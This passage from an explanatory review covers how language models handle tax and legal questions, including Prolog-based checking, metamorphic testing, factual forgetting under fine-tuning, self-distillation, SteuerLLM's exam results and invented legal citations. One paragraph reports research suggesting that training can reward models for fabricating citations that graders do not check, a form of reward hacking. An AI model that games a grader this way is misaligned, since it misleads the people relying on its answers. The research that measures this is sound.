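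Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, measured how well language models can do the translating. They used the 100 SARA cases about tax owed and counted an answer as right only if it matched to the nearest dollar. If a program failed to run properly within ten seconds, they counted it as an abstention. When the model used the hand-written rules, it also saw the five most similar cases with their translations. The table shows right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order:

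| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the statute and calculates the tax | 48 / 52 / 0 | 76 / 24 / 0 |
| Model writes both the rules and the facts in Prolog | 39 / 31 / 30 | 53 / 13 / 34 |
| Accept only if those two answers agree | 27 / 6 / 67 | 46 / 6 / 48 |
| People write the rules, model writes the facts | 87 / 8 / 5 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| Accept only if that answer agrees with the model's own calculation | 47 / 0 / 53 | 71 / 5 / 24 |

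Most of the benefit came from the hand-written rules. With them, the older GPT-4.1 did as well as GPT-5. Requiring agreement then removed all of GPT-4.1's errors, though 47 answers are too few to rule out an error rate of about 6%. For GPT-5, calculating twice and requiring agreement left 9 wrong answers, compared with 5 when one of the two answers came from the hand-written rules. Two different methods are less likely to share a mistake, but they can still misread the same fact.

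Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what the errors would cost. They counted overstated tax in full, charged a 20% penalty on large understatements and put each abstention at $270, the average American's cost of filing. With hand-written rules and no agreement test, GPT-5 cost $15.78 per case and GPT-4.1 cost $247.99, even though GPT-4.1 got one more case right. GPT-4.1's average is very uncertain and probably reflects a few large mistakes. The estimates are also too low for both models, because the formula assigns no cost to small understatements, for which a real taxpayer might later owe the missing tax with interest.

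The main obstacle is writing the rules. SARA covers nine simplified sections, and real statutes contain vague terms that no programmer can settle alone. Someone also has to update the program whenever the law changes. TaxLab's 3,142 rules for individual returns show that the work is possible for a well-defined task, and tax software companies already maintain similar programs. An accountant can follow the program's steps and know that they produced the answer, which is an advantage over a model's written reasoning.

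### Comparing answers to related cases

Often there is no program or known answer to compare a model's answer with. Metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, checks whether the model's answers to related questions are consistent. The tester changes the facts in a way that should have a predictable effect on the answer, then checks for that effect.

Suppose an unmarried father gives $30,000 in cash to each child in 2026. The exclusion applies to each recipient separately, so the taxable total for three children should be three times the total for one. The tester can check this without knowing the exclusion:

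| Model's mistake | One child | Three children | Is it three times as much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11,000 | $33,000 | Yes |
| One exclusion for the whole family | $11,000 | $71,000 | No |
| The 2024 exclusion | $12,000 | $36,000 | Yes |

The test catches the application error but misses the outdated figure, which affects both answers in the same way. A different relation might catch it. The exclusion has not fallen in any year since 2011, so the taxable part of a $30,000 gift should not be higher in 2026 than in 2025. A model that gives $11,000 for 2025 and $12,000 for 2026 has made a mistake, though the test does not show which answer is wrong. If the model used an $18,000 exclusion for both years, its answers would pass.

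The simplest relation is that irrelevant details should not affect the tax. Gogani-Khiabani, Trivedi and Chyi (2025) applied it in *Performance of LLMs on VITA test* to 130 questions from the exam for volunteers who help people on low incomes with their US tax returns. They wrote two new versions of each question, changing the names, wording and sometimes gender or age, but not the amounts. In one question, Jenny Smith, aged 57, became Laura Johnson, and the contribution to her health savings account came from her father instead of her mother.

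GPT-4 correctly answered 21 of the 32 original basic true-or-false questions and 58 of the 64 new versions. If rewording had made no difference, it would have got 42 of the new versions right, so it must have answered at least 16 differently from the originals. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on basic multiple-choice questions fell from 67% on the originals to 60% on the new versions. Both models are now old, so the figures illustrate the method better than they describe current reliability. Some of the changes may also be random, since a model can give different answers to an identical question. Running each version several times would help separate this random variation from the effect of rewording.

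A badly chosen relation between a change in the facts and the expected change in tax can make a test flag correct answers as errors. Changing a taxpayer's age from 47 to 48 usually has no effect on the tax, but changing a child's age from 16 to 18 can, so Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues ruled out changes of that kind. Tripling the number of children would not triple the taxable total if one child's money went into a trust. Someone who knows tax law has to choose the relations, but software can then apply them to thousands of cases.

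## What fine-tuning does to the facts a model has stored

Checking every answer takes time, so a tax firm might prefer to train the errors out of the model. Suppose one training example asks about the father who gives $30,000 to each of three children in 2026 and answers "3 × ($30,000 − $19,000) = $33,000". The example shows a format (a short answer with the working), a way of reasoning (one exclusion per recipient) and a fact (the exclusion is $19,000). Because every question in the training set comes with a definite answer, the model may also learn to always answer. It may learn all four even if the firm wants only the format and the reasoning.

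Researchers had long suspected that teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning would make it less reliable on others. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short questions about people, places and works, and varied the share of answers that the model did not already have. The more of these unknown answers it learned, the more errors it made on other questions, including ones it could answer before.

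### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

The experiment depends on knowing what the model could do before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues put each question to it in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. For every prompt they recorded the answer at temperature 0 and 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

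| Category | 10 answers at temperature 0 | 160 sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some right | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | None right | Some right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
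| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

If a model gave $19,000 as the 2026 gift tax exclusion in eight of ten prompts and $18,000 in the other two, the figure would be classed as "maybe known".

During fine-tuning, the model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on fresh test questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training set), when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had learned everything, and accuracy had dropped. When half the examples were unknown, it fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. A simple formula fits the results well:

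accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. When half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers the score by about 4 points, roughly the drop in the experiment.

The four-point drop understates the damage to facts the model had known well, because the test included many questions it could never answer. When Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known ones fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

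Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm. Replacing the answers in those examples with "I don't know", a simple form of training for abstention, also prevented the late decline. Fine-tuning could also improve the model's use of facts it had already stored. Training on "maybe known" facts gave 69.9% accuracy on other such facts, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known ones. Fine-tuning might therefore help a firm's model give the right exclusion more consistently if it already does so some of the time.

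The errors also spread to kinds of question outside the training set. Training the model on where one place is located could make it less accurate on who founded an unrelated company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to produce answers it had no basis for. They tested only one model, and later work points to a different cause.

### Losing old facts while learning new ones

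Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with open models. They call the effect factual forgetting, the loss of facts that a model could state before fine-tuning. They define hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right.

Researchers trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small model, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and held out other highly known facts for testing. Within one or two epochs the model learned the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of the training set, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the loss came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

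Kaplan and colleagues then trained only some of the model's parameters. Models of this type alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Earlier research links the feed-forward layers to stored facts.

| What they trained | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
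| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All parameters, with no new facts | None taught | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers prevented the loss but also almost all of the learning. That could suit a firm that wants a house format and will supply the tax figures some other way. These experiments don't show whether attention layers alone could learn a way of reasoning about tax, since the questions needed only a name as an answer. Another way to protect the original parameters is to freeze them all and train added layers, as was done for SteuerLLM, the German tax model.

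The recipe also needs adjusting for larger models. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, training all the attention parameters did not prevent forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only a single component of the attention layers. With ordinary fine-tuning, these models ended 11 to 12 points lower on held-out facts than when they were taught no new facts. They lost 18 to 19 points on "maybe known" facts. Obscure tax thresholds probably belong in this more easily forgotten group.

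### Self-distillation

A firm that does want to teach new facts needs a way to limit the damage. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a saved copy of the model guides its own later training. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy as the "teacher". They then trained the model (the "student") on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's probabilities:

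L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_distill = average over tokens of τ² · KL(p ‖ q)

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i))

L_task is the usual training loss, the average negative log probability of the correct tokens. The teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q, both calculated at temperature τ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart p and q are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The main experiment used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

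Suppose the teacher gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the student assigns the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. If it assigns 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23. On a new fact, L_task raises the probability of the correct answer, while the penalty limits how much the probabilities of the alternatives change.

With self-distillation, the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, and its accuracy on held-out facts ended at 90.8%, only about 2 points below its peak. Methods that limit changes to the parameters did much worse. The best of them, LoRA, left held-out accuracy at 83.4%. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small number of added parameters. The self-distillation penalty seems to work by preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers. In a related test, matching only the teacher's 76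 most likely tokens at each position worked as well as matching all of them, while matching 76 random tokens did not help.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested self-distillation on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation. However, the model given ordinary fine-tuning finished only 2.6 points below where it had started, and the test had just 229 questions.

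### Three explanations for the loss

Kaplan and colleagues considered three reasons why learning new facts might damage old ones. To separate them, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as `Loc_fcfb46ee`. The explanations predict different results for the random identifiers:

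| Explanation | How new facts cause errors | Predicted damage from random identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned answering behaviour | The model copies the habit of answering every question, whether or not it has the fact | As much as from name-like places |
| Limited capacity | New facts displace old ones as storage fills up | Growing with the number of facts |
| Interference | New facts change internal patterns that similar facts share | Little, however many facts there are |

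The model learned all the invented facts in both conditions. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million invented places with name-like labels, and by about 4 points after it learned a million random identifiers. A storage limit does not easily explain this difference, because both conditions required the model to store the same number of facts.

In a smaller test with 10,000 places, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with random text. Forgetting was 10.3 points with the full names, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two replaced, and 2.1 with fully random identifiers. The kinds of name that produced more forgetting were also those for which the model's internal patterns, before any fine-tuning, were more similar to its patterns for real cities.

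Their mathematical account treats each stored fact as a link between a pattern for the place and a direction for the answer. When the model learns a new fact, the effect on an old one is approximately a product:

change in the old fact's scores = push towards the new answer × overlap between the two places

Suppose training on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 2 for Bergadena. If Bergadena's overlap with Milan is 0.7, Greece also gains 1.4 on Italy for Milan. If Italy was ahead by only 1, the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, Greece would gain just 0.2 and the answer would not change. These changes add up, so forgetting increases with both the number of new facts and their overlap with old ones. A well-established fact is less likely to be forgotten because the correct answer has a larger lead. This account predicts which conditions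 will cause more forgetting, but not how much.

The results are strong evidence against a habit of answering that affects all questions equally. Fine-tuning may still have made the model more willing to guess when it lacked a fact, but the experiment could not test this because the model could answer all the held-out questions.

### What this could mean for near-identical tax provisions

If interference is the main cause, tax law may be an especially bad subject for this kind of training. Questions about the gift tax exclusions for 2026 and 2027 differ by only one digit. The ordinary exclusion and the one for a non-citizen spouse share most of their wording, and states often use the same terms for different limits. Teaching a model the 2027 amounts could therefore damage its stored 2026 amounts, and the wrong answer would probably be a real figure from a similar provision.

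This is a hypothesis, since Kaplan and colleagues tested places and countries, not years and dollar amounts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives it some indirect support. In its experiments, training on even a few entirely unknown facts could cause severe errors, which spread further between contexts with similar wording, whether or not the meanings were related. Learning new facts also reduced the model's attention to the key names in a question. Adding a few known facts late in training partly corrected the problem. In a tax question, the key word may be "2026" or "Ohio", and a model that gave it less weight could easily return the amount for another year or state.

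The damage may also be smaller, because thousands of documents state the federal gift tax exclusion, and a model may favour the correct figure by a wide enough margin to keep giving it after fine-tuning. A direct test would teach one model invented amounts for provisions worded like section 2503, teach another the same amounts under random labels, and compare how many real thresholds each model can no longer state correctly.

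### The habit of always answering

Fine-tuning may also teach a model to answer whether or not it knows the facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) studied this possibility, starting from an ordinary set of 3,468 conversations. The example answers in this set contain many facts, some of which the model being trained may never have learned, so the training rewards it for stating facts it does not know.

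The researchers rewrote the training answers to remove facts the model did not seem to know before fine-tuning. For each factual claim, a second model wrote five questions, and the model being tested answered each one twice before it was fine-tuned. The researchers kept a claim if at least two questions produced an answer supporting it and no more than two produced one contradicting it. About 79% of claims passed. The second model then rewrote each answer without the claims that failed, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

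After fine-tuning, Becker and colleagues asked Qwen 3 4B for biographies of 500 people. The unsupported claims in this table follow from the published percentages:

| | Original training answers | Rewritten training answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Claims that the evidence supported | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Claims that it did not support | About 9,000 | About 2,000 |

Rewriting the examples removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims and about half of the supported ones. Nearly all the refusals concerned people the ordinary model had made false statements about. The training answers were therefore part of the reason the model answered instead of refusing, at least in this small model. The same training set can cause a model both to forget facts and to guess overconfidently, and protecting old facts would not necessarily stop it from inventing an exclusion it had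 never learned.

### Fine-tuning on a company's own documentation

In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) tested a setup that a small organisation might use. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library, using a form of LoRA. On test questions very similar to the training ones, 18% of the answers were wrong and another 38% were right but contained extra details. The answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers, which leaves more room for unsupported statements.

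The researchers then tested 39 function and parameter names that were probably new to the model. The purpose of 23 of them was easy to guess from the name, as with `cancel_job`. The other 16 had less helpful names, such as `test_cache`. Only names that passed one test went on to the next:

| Test | Guessable names | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what it does | 20 of 23 passed | 3 of 16 passed |
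| Give the name for a described task | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Choose it from a list of similar names | 1 of 9 | None left to test |

The model seems to have inferred meanings from familiar words more than it learned them. A section number in the tax code gives even less of a hint than `test_cache`, so teaching a model citations this way may not work. But the reported 0% retrieval for uncommon names is based on only three names, although another 13 had already failed the first test.

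Porwal and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset and model were small. They also report no results from before fine-tuning, so the study cannot show that training made the model less accurate or caused its long answers. The chat model may have given long answers before fine-tuning too.

### Teaching facts through varied restatements

Manuals and tax statutes often state a fact only once. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that continued pretraining (further training in predicting the text of documents) was ineffective on a small collection. The usual remedy is to have a language model rewrite the documents in many forms, then train on those versions. This works much better than the experiments so far suggest.

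Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a model devise ways of studying each document, such as explaining it, linking its facts to others or turning it into a quiz. They compared this with simpler methods on 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, using Llama 3.1 8B:

| What the model trained on | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7% |
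| The documents, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Varied study material | 66% |

Without further training, the same model also scored 66% when the relevant documents were in its prompt. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stronger result on 974 questions about 200 Wikipedia passages. Training on rewritten versions of the passages raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 31% to 91%, almost exactly its score with the passages in its prompt. A model can therefore learn new facts reliably from further training, at least in some settings. One question-and-answer pair per fact, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, is a poor way to teach them.

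The amount of text needed varies widely. Tang and colleagues generated up to 3,200 versions of each passage, about 4,000 times the length of the original text. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which five variants of a fact were enough. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) propose a substitute for paraphrasing that needs less computation. They replace random tokens in the input during training and leave the text to be predicted unchanged.

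These methods appear less effective on material closer to tax. On questions about companies' financial filings, Lin and colleagues' best single method scored 27%, while the untrained model scored 44% when given the right document. On questions that only required finding a piece of information, the scores were 66% and 85%, a similar gap. Tang and colleagues reached only 57% on long documents. Tax questions often involve heavy numerical reasoning and fast-changing knowledge, both of which Tang and colleagues note remain untested.

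Training on more material can also make a model less accurate on what it has just learned. When Lin and colleagues trained on 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions dropped substantially. Asked who received an engineering award in 2010, one of the affected models named Geoffrey Hinton, but the source document lists him as the winner in a different year. Giving the 2025 tax threshold for 2026 would be the same kind of mistake. A higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, and a larger share of ordinary pretraining text restored the lost accuracy, though the researchers do not know why the extra text helped.

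Tax amounts also have to be updated repeatedly. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small Qwen3 models 20 invented facts one after another. At the end, the main model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if they had repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% if they had used 24 varied examples per fact.

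How well the model remembered a fact depended on how it was taught later ones. In a separate test, it learned one fact and then ten more. It retained 44–48% accuracy on the first fact if the ten later ones came with varied examples and 8–9% if they did not, regardless of how it had learned the first. Part of the difference may be because repeating one sentence changed the model's parameters more.

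Some of the forgotten facts left a trace. Among facts that were taught by repetition and that the model could no longer use in any answer, the statement typically kept 69% of its original gain in log-probability. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. The model may have lost access to the old fact while keeping some record of it, but O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the right answers could be recovered. Most of their invented facts also contradicted ordinary knowledge, whereas a new tax threshold only replaces an old one. Even so, a firm that fine-tuned its model after every tax announcement would need to retest the older amounts each time, including those for years whose returns clients can still amend.

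## What happened when models were trained on tax law and other law

Experiments with invented places and obscure Wikipedia facts show what training can do to a model's memory, but a tax firm needs to know what happens with real law. A good test would ask one model the same questions before and after training, using questions that do not appear in the training data. It would count right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and fabricated authorities separately. These made-up results for 100 tax questions show why:

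| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Answers citing a section that does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| After training | 55 | 45 | 0 | 3 |

The model now gives 45 wrong answers instead of 30, because it no longer declines to answer any questions. A company that published only the first and last columns would still report a clear success.

None of the studies of tax and legal models below reports all four numbers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out a stricter design for citations in general. It counts the citations that the same base models fabricate at each stage of training. Some of its questions have no answer, so any citation for them must be fabricated. The study tests the idea that training itself can encourage fabrication, because a fake citation looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't check it.

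### Training SteuerLLM

The most detailed evidence on tax comes from SteuerLLM, the German model that Wind and colleagues released in February 2026. They had about 1,800 real exam questions from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, too few to train a large model, so they generated more. For each question, software searched the web for German tax material and passed the most similar passages to a general-purpose model, which wrote an answer. That model then wrote three new questions on the same material, which went through the same steps in the next round. This produced 605,717 question-and-answer pairs. The researchers kept 485,092 after removing duplicates, failed answers and answers with fewer than three sources.

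If the passages lacked enough information, the model had to reply with a fixed phrase such as "Es tut mir Leid" ("I'm sorry"), and software deleted the pair. This kept many unsupported answers out of the training data, but it also removed examples of a model replying that it could not answer.

The researchers built SteuerLLM from Mistral Small, which they list at 24 billion parameters. They inserted eight new layers at intervals, which brought the total to 28 billion. Each new layer started as a copy of a neighbouring one, with some parameters set to zero so that it had little effect at first. They trained only these layers and the parts that convert tokens into numbers and back, first on 6.3 billion tokens of German text and then on about 1.5 million instructions and answers. They aimed to add tax knowledge without damaging general abilities, but the exam that followed tested only tax.

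### The exam results

SteuerEx, the test that Wind and colleagues built, has 115 questions from 18 real exams at the same university, worth 1,035.5 points in total. The models answered from memory, without search tools. The table compares SteuerLLM with the instruction-tuned version of Mistral Small, which is the closest available "before" model. It also includes DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and the average student:

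| Subject | Questions | Mistral Small | SteuerLLM | DeepSeek-R1 | Average student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax | 44 | 18% | 38% | 38% | 57% |
| Fundamentals of tax law | 56 | 29% | 41% | 62% | 57% |
| Fiscal code | 3 | 10% | 14% | 20% | 54% |
| Income tax | 4 | 26% | 24% | 32% | 63% |
| Partnerships | 4 | 10% | 18% | 35% | 60% |
| Value-added tax | 4 | 27% | 35% | 40% | 56% |
| All subjects | 115 | 20% | 28% | 39% | Not given |

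The overall figures are averages from a resampling procedure that draws questions at random until their maximum points add up to exactly 1,035.5. The procedure favours questions worth few points, because they fit more easily near the end of each draw. The actual scores were higher, at 22.7% for Mistral Small, 32.9% for SteuerLLM and 44.2% for DeepSeek-R1. SteuerLLM leads Mistral Small by 8 percentage points in the resampled averages and 10 in the actual scores, and both leads are statistically significant.

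About four fifths of the gain came from corporate tax and the fundamentals, which account for 100 of the 115 questions. In income tax, the subject that most individuals would ask about, SteuerLLM scored slightly lower than Mistral Small. The difference is about 4 points out of 189, spread over four long questions, so it isn't evidence that training did harm, but it does mean that the benefit in corporate tax may not carry over to other subjects. The fiscal code results come from only three questions. Their published margin of error is zero, but this is a side effect of resampling so few questions and doesn't show how precise the score is.

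DeepSeek-R1 did better than SteuerLLM overall without special tax training, though it is about 24 times as large. Wind and colleagues also gave it a much higher limit on generated text, to leave room for its reasoning. All these models are now old, so the results do not show whether tax training would still help a current model.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% in the fundamentals, above the student average of 57%, although Wind and colleagues write that average students beat every model in all six subjects. The comparison is rough because the student averages come from a slightly different set of points. SteuerLLM scored below the student average in every subject but beat the weakest student in four.

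It is also unclear whether the test questions were new to SteuerLLM. The 1,800 questions used to start generating its training data came from the same university as the 115 test questions, and Wind and colleagues do not say that they kept the two sets apart. They did remove generated pairs that duplicated one of the 1,800. But if a test question was among the 1,800, the software could have generated similar questions, and some of SteuerLLM's lead would then come from familiarity with the exam.

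### What the exam score leaves out

Wind and colleagues divided the model solutions into 752 statements worth between 0.5 and 13 points each. GPT-4o compared each answer with these statements one at a time and awarded between zero and the maximum points for each statement. An answer lost no points for a false claim that matched no statement in the solution.

Suppose a gift tax question is worth 10 points: 3 for saying that the exclusion applies to each child separately, 2 for the amount, 3 for saying that a couple who split gifts must file a return, and 2 for the deadline. One answer says only that the exclusion applies to each child separately, and scores 3. Another says this and gives the right amount, but also claims that no return is necessary and cites a nonexistent "section 2503(q)". It scores 5 despite making two false statements.

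SteuerLLM's higher score means that its answers contained more of what the examiners wanted. Nobody counted its false statements, invented sections or abstentions, so it is unclear whether SteuerLLM hallucinated less or more often.

According to Wind and colleagues, smaller general models often scored close to zero, with fragmentary answers. SteuerLLM earned partial or middling marks much more often, and occasionally high ones. Training may have turned many nearly empty answers into partly right ones. Partly right answers are useful to a tax adviser who will check them, but they could mislead a taxpayer, because a full answer with one wrong threshold looks more reliable than a fragment. The scores can't confirm this explanation, because a long answer that is wrong throughout gets the same zero as a blank one. Some of the low scores may have been confident errors that training corrected.

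The marking is also uncertain. When three people with tax backgrounds graded the same 20 statements, they all agreed on only three. On average, the highest and lowest marks for a statement were 38 percentage points apart. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.367. The researchers had deliberately picked many partly correct statements, which are the hardest to grade, so agreement on a whole exam might be higher.

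GPT-4o's marks ranked statements in much the same order as human marks, with a rank correlation of 0.718 over 59 statements. Separate correlations for four models, including SteuerLLM, were similar. But rank correlation measures only the order of the marks, so the correlation for SteuerLLM would stay the same if GPT-4o gave each of its answers a few extra points for reading like an exam solution. Mistral Small was not among the four models, so the check provides little evidence about the gap between it and SteuerLLM. Random grading errors matter less because they tend to cancel out over 752 statements.

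A second tax benchmark adds little on this question. *TaxPraBen* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on about 7,300 Chinese tax tasks, from reciting provisions to planning a company's tax. The only tax-related model, YaYi2, did worse than some smaller general models, and the researchers concluded that specialist fine-tuning does not guarantee strong results. They describe YaYi2 as fine-tuned on tax data, but their list of models shows it as pretrained, with no base model. It therefore has no earlier version to compare it with, and it might have done even worse without the tax data. The benchmark also scores most written answers by their similarity to a reference text, so an answer with last year's threshold could score almost as well as one with the right figure.

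### Does training only change the form of the errors?

Some people argue that specialist training does not remove errors but only makes them harder to notice. The claim combines several possible changes, and the evidence for each is different. In this table, "shown" means that a study measured the change in a model before and after legal training, and "suggested" means that the evidence is indirect or mixed:

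| Claimed change | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer invented citations | Shown | Citations improved in three models |
| More real citations misapplied | Suggested | One model, after one stage of training |
| More fluent legal style | Suggested | Answers became more like reference answers |
| Fewer abstentions | Untested for tax | A legal model abstained more than its base |
| Outdated rules fixed in place | Untested | No test across a change in the law |

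The argument would be stronger if specialist training made only superficial changes to a model. Researchers have apparently not measured this for law, but they have for medicine. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, compared medical models with the general models they came from. When the models processed medical articles, nearly the same internal units were active in both versions. Small changes can still have large effects, however. Removing the parameter changes that the researchers attributed to fine-tuning cut one model's average accuracy on medical tests from 72% to 25%, but another's only from 79.3% to 78.9%. The study did not count false statements, so it does not show how fine-tuning affected those errors.

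### Invented and misapplied citations

The most recent direct comparison of invented citations is between GLM 5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a version that Z.ai trained further on law. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, tested both on questions from Thai court cases. The legal version still invented 11.1% of the sections it cited, compared with 14.9% for the original.

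A model with a lower rate of invented sections per citation can still invent more sections per answer if it cites more. At these rates, an answer from the original model with four citations would contain 0.60 invented sections on average, while an answer from the legal version with six citations would contain 0.67.

Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, report the effect of each stage of training on two older models. Their 1,988 test questions concern Chinese civil and criminal law. They first trained the models on about 16,000 answers that GPT-4-turbo had written with the text of real statutes. In the second stage, preference training, the models learned to favour those answers over their own faulty ones. A citation counted as fully correct only if the name of the law, the number and the content were all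 right:

| Model and stage | Citations fully correct | Relevance of the cited law (0–10) | Truth of the legal claims (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, before | 7.5% | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, after example answers | 24.2% | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, after preference training | 27.4% | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| GLM4 9B, before | 6.5% | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| GLM4 9B, after example answers | 26.9% | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| GLM4 9B, after preference training | 38.4% | 7.0 | 9.1 |

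The second row is the best evidence that real but misapplied citations replace invented ones. Qwen2 became three times as likely to cite a law correctly, but the laws it cited were on average less relevant to the question. GLM4 did not show this pattern, and the preference training reversed it in Qwen2, so the side effect seems to depend on the model and the training method. Even the best version got more than 60% of its citations at least partly wrong.

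The first test does not count invented laws separately, because a citation can also fail for a wrong number or misquoted wording. The researchers also used the same measure to choose examples for the preference training, which could have improved the score more than the underlying ability. Three lawyers reviewed 100 sampled answers, and the automatic verdict on citations matched their majority view 98% of the time.

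Misapplied citations can also become more common while the model improves. Suppose a model gives ten citations, of which seven are invented, one is real but misapplied, and two are right. After training, one is invented, three are misapplied and six are right. Misapplied citations have tripled, but bad citations overall have halved, from eight to four. The remaining errors are harder to catch, because a database search would expose only one of the four, compared with seven of the original eight.

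More accurate citations also do not necessarily mean better answers. In the Thai test, OpenThai 2.0 Legal cited slightly more of the right sections from memory than Nemotron 3 Nano, a closely related general model. It scored 0.07 out of 1 on a measure of how correct and complete the citations were, compared with 0.02 for Nemotron. But under the Thai bar exam's marking scheme, its answers scored 1.16 out of 10, slightly below Nemotron's 1.22. This comparison is weaker than the one between the two GLM models, because Nemotron 3 Nano is not the exact model that OpenThai was built from.

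### Legal style

Hu, Gan and colleagues also measured how closely the answers resembled reference answers edited by legal experts. GLM4's score on ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words, rose from 0.15 to 0.34 after both stages of training. The share of fully correct citations was still only 38%, so answers could come much closer to an expert's wording while citing the law wrongly.

Some of the resemblance may come from the trained model learning to write like GPT-4-turbo rather than learning legal style. GPT-4-turbo wrote the training answers, and a language model such as GPT-4-turbo drafted many of the reference answers before the experts edited them.

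In direct comparisons, GPT-4-turbo as judge rated the trained GLM4 model at least as highly as GPT-4o more than 75% of the time. GPT-4o had scored slightly higher for the truth of its legal claims (9.3 compared with 9.1) but much lower for correct citations (16%). The judge may have rewarded style, better citations or both. No one has tested whether people are more likely to believe a wrong answer from a legally trained model. A study could give taxpayers the same wrong figure in plain or lawyerly prose and compare how many check it.

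### Abstentions

SteuerLLM's training data might be expected to discourage abstention, since the researchers removed the replies that said the passages were insufficient. But Wind and colleagues did not measure abstention, and the best evidence from law points the other way. El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, compared Mistral 7B with SaulLM, a version of it with further training on legal documents. They asked 8,920 short questions, such as who wrote the majority opinion in a case. The wrong answers below follow from the published percentages:

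| Prompt | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, told to say "I don't know" if unsure | Mistral 7B | 59.4% | 34.8% | 5.8% |
| | SaulLM | 48.9% | 11.3% | 39.8% |
| Five examples, no such instruction | Mistral 7B | 59.5% | 39.7% | 0.8% |
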